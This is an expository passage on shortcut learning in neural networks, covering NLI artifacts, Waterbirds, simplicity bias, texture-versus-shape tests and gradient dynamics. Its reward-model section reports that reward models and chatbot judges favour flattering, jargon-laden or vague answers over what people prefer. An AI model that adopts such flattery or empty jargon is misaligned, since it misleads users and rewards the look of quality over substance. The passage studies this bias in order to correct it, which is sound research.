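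The workers had developed habits, some of which may have come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines used a premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment replaced the dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick". In the dataset, general words came to indicate entailment, and purpose clauses came to indicate neutrality. The word "cat" came to indicate contradiction, probably because so many of the original pictures showed dogs.

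Like crowd workers, physicians and language models leave such clues in the sentences they write. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reports them in sentences written by physicians. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did better on those from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar clues.

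Annotators also sometimes wrote an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, and MultiNLI showed a similar pattern. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training set that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle those cases with a second shortcut about negation.

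McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether models use the overlap rule. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. In every example the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, but in half of them the premise does not imply the hypothesis. The test covers three versions of the rule. The table gives the results for BERT, one of the best language models of the time, after training on MultiNLI.

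| The hypothesis is made of | Conflict example (premise → hypothesis) | BERT's accuracy when entailment is correct | BERT's accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| words from the premise, in any order | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The judges heard the actors resigned. → The judges heard the actors. | 99% | 4% |
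| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test. HANS has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and scores of 4% and 16% mean the model was applying a wrong rule fairly consistently. It got every example wrong when the hypothesis just swapped the subject and object.

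The templates produce some awkward sentences, so McCoy and colleagues also gave part of the test to people. Crowd workers got 76% right, well below the 92% others had reported for the same population on MultiNLI. But their accuracy was similar whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%, rounded to the nearest percent, and its score on MultiNLI barely changed. This shows that the network could learn to tell the cases apart and that the original data had contained too little evidence for it to do so. It is less clear whether the network had learned the intended rule. On a separate set of sentence pairs with comparisons such as "more nasty than",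 the extra training raised accuracy on conflict examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Language models released in 2024 and 2025 had a related problem with sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) found that the OLMo-2 models associated grammatical patterns with particular domains, and that these associations could sometimes override a prompt's meaning. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the same effect on part of a public instruction dataset.

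### Reward models and jargon

A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

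Those figures can't show whether the annotators liked jargon itself or something that tends to come with it, such as expertise. The researchers therefore made pairs of answers that were meant to differ in only one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had the style of a rewritten text. The features were length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

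On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a model is making a mistake. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges also overvalued flattery, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

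Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' scores on a general benchmark held steady.

The link to the training data is plausible but incomplete. Annotators' preference for responses with jargon (54.4%) seems too slight to account for so much disagreement. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real knowledge, which would make it a useful cue except when someone adds it without adding knowledge.

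### The general method

To test whether a model relies on a suspected feature, a researcher collects examples where that feature agrees with the intended one and examples where the two conflict, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The researcher then counts how often the model's answers follow each feature.

If there are two possible labels, and A is the model's accuracy on the agreeing examples and C its accuracy on the conflict examples, then 1 − C is the share of conflict answers that follow the suspected feature. A model that uses only the intended feature has A = C = 1, and one that uses only the shortcut has A = 1 and C = 0. A model that guesses has A = C = 0.5, so A is needed to distinguish partial reliance on the shortcut from guessing. On the HANS examples where the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, BERT had A = 95% and C = 16%, which average to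 about 56%. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that BERT was guessing.

Researchers can create conflict examples by filling in templates, editing existing examples or resampling real data. Templates give precise control but can produce unnatural sentences. Editing starts from natural text or pictures but may change more than one feature. Resampling leaves the examples unchanged but needs enough exceptions in the data.

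In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used resampling to vary the correlation between scanner and disease in a set of photoacoustic images, which are made by sending pulses of light into tissue and recording the sound that comes back. The images showed people with and without peripheral artery disease and came from two scanners of the same model. The correlation, φ, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation. Disease classifiers trained with φ = −0.5 did well on test sets with the same or a stronger negative correlation, and got steadily worse as the test correlation weakened and then became positive. Classifiers trained with φ = 0 performed about equally well on all the test sets. When scanner and disease matched perfectly in training, the classifiers' answers depended only on the scanner.

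### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is one of the most widely used datasets for studying spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background (*ExMap*, 2024, lists the group sizes).

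| Group | Training pictures | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95.0%. Average accuracy therefore says little about whether a model recognises birds. Worst-group accuracy is more informative:

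worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (correct answers in g) / (pictures in g)

The background rule scores 0% on this measure. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds to make the small groups easier to measure.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, with the groups in the same proportions as in training, but its worst-group accuracy, on waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. That group makes up only 1.2% of the pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

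The same network had classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have partly memorised those exceptions, because it did much worse on new pictures of the same kind. A strong penalty on large weights, which made it harder for networks to fit every picture, lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, while average accuracy was still 95.7%. Stopping the training early gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% and an average of 93.8%, close to what the background rule would score. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on the dataset. Methods that use the group labels during training can raise it considerably.

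Waterbirds has weaknesses as a benchmark. It has only two classes, and Lynch and colleagues cite evidence that balancing them removes most of its difficulty. They built Spawrious as a harder alternative, with computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location. Some of the original Waterbirds labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a corrected version.

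### What these tests can miss

Conflict tests and worst-group accuracy only cover features someone has thought of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network could tell perfectly which of the two an image came from, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Testing only for differences between hospitals would have missed this difference within one hospital.

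Dividing the data into groups can also hide variation within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changing the mix of species in Waterbirds' minority group lowered the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods. One of them, which had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original test, lost about 34.7%.

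Models can use several features at once, which makes a score hard to interpret. A worst-group accuracy of 60% could come from a network that weighs bird and background together in every picture, or from one that recognises some species reliably and uses the background for the rest. Editing examples doesn't always separate features either. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give of their length test, the longer version of a short sentence about the benefits of exercise also adds technical vocabulary and mentions stress hormones, so a model that prefers it might be responding to length, jargon or the extra information.

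Removing a known shortcut from the data can create another. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right. But if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains only in entailed and neutral examples and becomes evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing such clues across the labels instead.

Researchers often look for shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a model's answer. These maps can reveal a shortcut that occupies its own part of the image. Bender and colleagues found that, as the correlation between scanner and disease increased, the highlighted areas moved from the tissue towards the edges of the image and the region above the skin, where noise from the scanners was most visible.

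A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. Even after the researchers had corrected the images for known scanner defects, a network could still identify the scanner from patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, with an AUC of 0.98. A heatmap that highlights tissue would therefore not prove that a classifier is using signs of disease. In the X-rays, a heatmap might highlight the metal token and lead someone to cover it, but most of the rest of the image would still reveal the hospital. Zech and colleagues call such heatmaps inexact.

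### Searching for features nobody has named

Automatic methods can now suggest candidate features, but people still have to judge them. One simple approach is to compare a model's accuracy across many subsets of the data and examine the subsets where it does badly, which requires some record of how the examples differ. Ye and colleagues describe a method called Discover and Cure, which looks for concepts whose link to the label changes between parts of the data. It can find an unexpected correlation, but only among concepts that people have listed in advance. Lynch and colleagues cite early demonstrations that use models that describe images to find spurious correlations a classifier relies on.

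For text classifiers, a method called BEE extracts associations from the trained model itself. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) use it in *idSCD*. The model represents each keyword u as a vector e_u and each class y as a vector of weights w_y. The method scores a keyword and a class by

score(u, y) = cos(e_u, w_y) − the smallest value of cos(e_u, w_y′) over all classes y′

where cos, the cosine similarity, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The subtraction gives a low score to any word that is about equally similar to every class. If a word has a similarity of 0.30 to "fear" and its lowest similarity to any class is 0.05, its score for "fear" is 0.25.

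Gobeajă and colleagues used these scores to identify, without error, which dataset had been left out of a model's training data. They trained one model on a group of datasets and another on the same group with one dataset removed, then compared the difference in scores with the scores of models trained on a single dataset. The result is good evidence that the method picks up patterns specific to a dataset, but the researchers used the scores only to identify datasets and did not try to interpret individual keywords. In an emotion classifier, a high score for "terrified" under "fear" would be intended, while a high score for the name of a website would probably be spurious. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so someone still has to decide which associations to test with conflict examples.

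## Which feature does a network choose when several predict the label equally well?

When two features predict every training label, networks tend to choose the same one across training runs. In most controlled experiments, they choose the feature that requires the simplest rule, although researchers measure simplicity in several ways.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* tested this with the diagonal dataset, in which colour, size, shape and orientation vary together. The researchers started from DSprites, a collection of 737,280 computer-made pictures on a black background. It covers every combination of three shapes (triangle, square and ellipse), six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. They added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 pictures. They then grouped each of the four features into three classes and kept only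 pictures in which the four classes matched. Position varied at random.

They did the same with UTKFace, a set of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, using two classes for each attribute. In such a training set, the first label might apply only to younger women of one ethnicity, and the second only to older men of another.

On both collections, the researchers trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns to combine information from them. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights, then measured each network's unbiased accuracy for every feature.

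On DSprites, the networks relied almost entirely on colour. All three architectures scored close to 100% when scored by colour, and the fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% by every other feature, as a pure colour rule would. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of matched features, the networks favoured scale instead.

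The results for faces were less clear-cut. All three architectures generally preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single attribute dominated or explained the networks' perfect scores on diagonal images. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. But a mixture of the labelled features could produce a similar pattern. A network that took a majority vote among ethnicity, gender and age would label every diagonal face correctly and score only 75% on each attribute. The practical concern in either case is that a network trained to classify faces by age would probably rely on ethnicity if the two coincided in its training data.

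Changing the architecture changed the outcome for the stars and moons, so the paper goes too far in attributing the order solely to the nature of the features. It bases this claim on how stable the order was, but three architectures can treat colour the same way and still differ on other features.

### Do simple rules take up more of the space of weights?

The paper's explanation rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The complexity of a feature is then the complexity of the simplest function that can label the data by that feature with almost no errors:

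K(feature) = min K(f), over all functions f whose error is below a small threshold δ

Earlier theoretical work had found that if someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability p(f) that the network computes a particular function f has a ceiling of roughly

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a is a positive constant and b is another constant. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor. Complex functions are therefore rare among all possible settings of the weights, and training is more likely to end at a simple one. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that every simple function is common. It also describes random weights, whereas the experiments concern trained ones.

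Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers trained ResNet20 networks of different widths and counted the parameters in the smallest one that could learn to label the pictures by a given feature with less than 1% training error. To estimate how much of the weight space leads to each feature, they took a ResNet20 that already followed one feature, shifted its weights by varying amounts, and retrained it on the diagonal pictures. The further they could shift the weights before the network switched to another feature, the larger the first feature's "basin of attraction".

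| Feature | Parameters needed | Order of preference | Order by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | about 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | about 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

No network they tried was large enough to learn orientation to the required accuracy, so its figure is a lower bound.

The parameter counts follow the order of preference exactly, but there are only four features, and two orderings of four items match by chance once in 24 times. The count also depends on both how long a rule is and how easily training finds it in this type of network. A stronger test would change the complexity of one feature, for instance by replacing the plain colours with barely distinguishable shades, and see whether the preference changed too. The paper doesn't estimate the complexity of the face attributes, so the idea that networks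 prefer ethnicity because skin colour is simple rests on an analogy with DSprites.

The basins provide weaker support than the parameter counts because they put shape ahead of scale. They are also not independent of the preference they are meant to explain, since the researchers measured both by training networks on the diagonal pictures and recording which feature the networks ended up using.

### Can an untrained network predict the choice?

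Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily features could be decoded from a network before training, so the measure does not depend on how training turns out. They made 100,000 images by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. They fed images through the untrained network and fitted a linear classifier to the activity in one of its upper layers to test whether each feature could be recovered. Random weights scramble an image without destroying all the information in it, so much of it was still recoverable. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The classifier recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network.

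They then trained networks on sets of 4,900 images in which two features predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to decode. The order was the same in ResNet-50 and in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, training even made the less decodable feature harder to decode, although that feature predicted every label.

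These vision results concern what information a layer contains, which is not quite the same as what the network uses to answer. Still, based on them, Hermann and Lampinen suggested examining an untrained network to forecast, with little computation, which features it might use. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) followed up with a similar set of colours, shapes and textures, and found that complexity is only one of several influences on how a network represents a feature.

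Learning time is another measure of how easy a feature is to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with two features, each sufficient to identify one of three classes. One was how scattered pixels were distributed (evenly, towards the centre or towards the corners), and the other was a code of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on images with both features, got 96% right when tested on the scattered pixels alone and 33%, the same as guessing, on the symbols alone. When trained only on the symbols, it reached 100%, but this took about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scattered pixels. Networks with up to ten hidden layers behaved similarly.

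### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a simpler feature, for artificial data, as one that lets a decision boundary separate the classes with fewer straight pieces. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. In a more complex "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

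Shah and colleagues combined one linear feature with 49 more complex "five-slab" features, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on them. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced every network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features did not change the networks' predictions or their confidence. A wide network still relied only on the linear feature when there were 249 complex ones. Networks could learn the complex features, because when the linear feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the others.

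They found the same pattern with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit to classify the pictures, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on just the vehicles.

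Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs have d coordinates, of which one is linear, one is a 3-slab feature and the rest are noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab coordinate, which have barely changed from their starting values. This is probably because early training picks up linear correlations with the label, and a 3-slab feature has none if its two outer slabs are equally common. One class is in the middle and the other is on both sides, so the feature has the same average in both classes.

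It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. The features in those datasets also differed greatly in difficulty. When the difference is smaller, networks may rely substantially on more than one feature, and the networks trained on faces did not settle on any one labelled attribute. Simplicity bias is well supported as a tendency, but the stronger claim that networks use only the simplest feature holds for particular constructed datasets.

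### Texture against shape in photographs

The best-known test of feature preference on natural images is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The shape-bias score counts only answers that match one of the two source categories:

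shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The training data contributed a lot to the networks' preference for texture. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still included the correct ImageNet category in its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch-based network's score fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on these pictures, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. *Adopting a human developmental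 visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on human visual development also makes networks rely more on shape.

In ImageNet, unlike in the diagonal pictures, shape and texture may not predict the label equally well. A preference for texture could therefore come from the network, from texture being more predictive in ImageNet, or from both. Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred shape when the two were equally predictive, which is a reason to doubt that a preference for texture is a fixed property of convolutional networks.

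In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the original test measured texture at all. They object that the repainted images carried over colours and fragments of outline along with texture, and that the texture filled the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

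Burgert and colleagues removed features one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They shuffled the pieces of images cut into a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text.

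| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. Their comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because by their measurements smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may reflect this difference. They acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

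Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. When people tried to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also criticise the shape bias score, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

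Their replacement test has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half chosen for distinctive shapes (such as hourglasses) and half for distinctive textures (such as brain coral). It measures how high the correct category ranks among all the network's possible answers. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the tests measure different things. Removing texture shows whether a network can classify images without it, and presenting each feature on its own shows whether the network can recognise it. A network could pass both tests for shape and still follow texture when the two disagree. Only a test that puts them in conflict can reveal this, and the existing one used flawed images. The newer evidence shows that convolutional networks are not blind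 to shape, but it doesn't show which feature they follow in a clear, balanced conflict.

### Is a preference for simple rules a fault?

Without such a preference, networks might not generalise at all. Of the 729 rules that fit the three-by-three diagonal dataset, 727 are arbitrary mixtures of colour and shape. A learner that chose at random among all 729 would almost never choose the colour rule or the shape rule. A bias towards simplicity eliminates the mixtures and grue-like rules, though the network may still choose colour when people meant shape.

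*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple functions and many real tasks have fairly simple solutions. The number of possible functions grows as 2^K with their complexity K, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If networks favour each function in proportion to 2^(−K), this bias cancels the growth in number. The paper also warns that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find when a task needs them.

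The simplest rule may be fragile even when every correlation holds. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the networks relied on the one linear feature out of 50, and a rule that averaged all 50 would have tolerated much larger disturbances. When the researchers looked for a small change to the inputs that would fool a network, 99.6% of the change they found was to the linear feature. The networks also stayed confident when every complex feature contradicted the linear one, so their confidence could not be used to detect the conflict.

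Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show how the same bias can do harm or good. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, the expected cost of a model p, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. If two features predict the label equally well, their D terms are equal, and the simpler one has the lower cost however large N becomes. A more complex feature can win only if it predicts better, and then only once there are enough examples to repay its longer description.

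If the intended feature is the complex one, this bias favours the shortcut. But a spurious feature can be complex too. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five, and added to each image a faint code, a column of pixels that indicated the image's source. Using the code meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. Their theory predicts that a network will rely on the digit's shape when it has little data and start to use the code when it has more, which makes it less reliable on images from new sources. Their networks changed features in the predicted order.

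Whether the simplicity bias helps also depends on the kind of task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, altered the bias by changing the activation function, the small formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. The standard one, ReLU, pushes networks towards simple functions. The researchers searched for a better formula for each dataset. On four classic image-classification datasets, the search brought almost no improvement, and when it started from ReLU it produced a formula close to a variant already in wide use. On tables of data, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer abruptly, the new formulas let networks learn more complex functions and match decision trees, which usually do better. When several features of an image predicted the label, the choice of formula could change which feature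 a network learned. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes between types of image task rather than concluding that the bias helps with all of them.

The same order of preference among features can cause trouble in one task and be right for another, depending on whether the intended feature gives the simplest rule that fits the training data. It often does. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial photographs depended heavily on texture, and fields and residential areas do differ largely in texture. In medical images, networks relied more on colour, which can carry diagnostic information.

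This makes it risky to treat simplicity as a sign that a feature is spurious. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a family of correction methods that do this. Some of them assume that whatever a network learns in its first few passes through the data is the unwanted feature, and train a second network to differ from the first. That works if the intended feature is shape and the shortcut is colour, but in the reverse case it pushes the second network away from the intended feature.

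## Why can training prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one?

Networks tend to rely on simple features, but this tendency doesn't explain how training leads them to do so. Most networks learn by gradient descent, starting from small weights and changing every weight a little at each step in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the change depends partly on how large a feature is in the input, and that is unrelated to how well the feature predicts the label.

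### A feature four times as large

Take a model with two inputs and a label y that is either 1 or −1. The first input always equals ay and the second always equals by. Both predict the label perfectly, and a and b only set their scale. The model's output is

f = w₁·(ay) + w₂·(by)

and both weights start at zero. If training minimises the squared error ½(y − f)², each step changes the weights by

Δw₁ = η·a·e and Δw₂ = η·b·e, with e = 1 − (a·w₁ + b·w₂)

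where η is the learning rate and e is the error that remains, which is the same for every example. The two weights therefore grow in the ratio a to b. To get the output, the model multiplies each weight by its input, so scale counts a second time, and the contributions a·w₁ and b·w₂ are in the ratio a² to b².

With a = 4 and b = 1, training stops when the two features' contributions add up to 1, with 16/17 from the larger feature and 1/17 from the smaller. The larger feature accounts for 94% of the decision, so it determines the prediction when the two conflict. It would account for 80% if it were twice as large as the other feature, and 99% if it were ten times as large. With cross-entropy loss, the weights would keep growing, but in the same ratio.

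This is the Rescorla–Wagner equation again, with a² and b² as the saliences of the two cues. The data don't require this outcome, because any weights with a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, including those that give the first input zero weight.

### Predictivity and availability

The two features in this example have equal predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. They differ in availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied predictivity and availability separately to see whether availability can outweigh predictivity.

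For each example, the researchers drew two noisy numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended feature. Both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label. The researchers then multiplied each number by a chosen scale and embedded it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. The ratio of the two scales set the shortcut's relative availability.

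Since both features were noisy, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier:

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here ŷ is the prediction, 1 or −1, and the averages are over 900 evenly spaced test points. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the intended feature. In one setting, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, and the noise in the two had a correlation of 0.6. The optimal classifier in that setting gives the intended feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

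The networks often favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and with a large enough difference in scale they favoured the shortcut even though it was less predictive. One network shown in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the intended feature and 85% predictivity, adding layers increased the bias. With equal predictivity and a scale ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than a linear network of the same size. A single hidden layer of such units was enough to produce the bias, while linear models were nearly unbiased.

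In images, the counterpart of scale is the number of pixels a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues drew images of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds in Waterbirds may have the same effect. When the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive and gradually made the background more predictive, accuracy on conflict examples fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the birds, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

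### Why were the linear models almost unbiased?

Linear models show almost no bias when the features are noisy, but the linear model in the derivation above gave 94% of the decision to one of two equally good features because those features were perfectly redundant. With noisy features, only one linear combination of the inputs minimizes the squared error. If one feature becomes four times as large, its best weight becomes a quarter as large and its contribution stays the same. Gradient descent may take longer to find the right weight for a small feature, but it will find it with enough training. With perfectly redundant features, a whole line of solutions minimizes the error, so the starting point and the path of training determine which one the model reaches. A network with ReLU units can bend its decision boundary around noisy points in many ways, so its solution probably also depends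 on the starting point and the path of training.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased and ReLU networks are not, but this supports the experiments less than it seems to. The proof assumes that the noise is very small. It measures bias by how much the learned function changes shape when someone rescales a feature. Under these assumptions, the linear network's function is proportional to

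a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂

where μ is the distance of a feature's class averages from zero. There is only one such function, so its shape cannot change, and the measure is zero by construction. Yet for equally predictive features, this function weights them in the ratio a₁² to a₂², exactly as in the derivation. For ReLU networks, a difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. The experiments are the better evidence.

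### Gradient starvation

When a network already classifies an example correctly and with confidence, that example has little left to teach. With cross-entropy, the push that an example gives to the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, the output multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1). At the start of training m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 4, the factor is 0.018, so a second feature in the same example now learns about 28 times more slowly.

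Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. The network learns the frequent feature from every example, and by the time it has made progress on the rarer one, most of the error that would drive further learning is gone.

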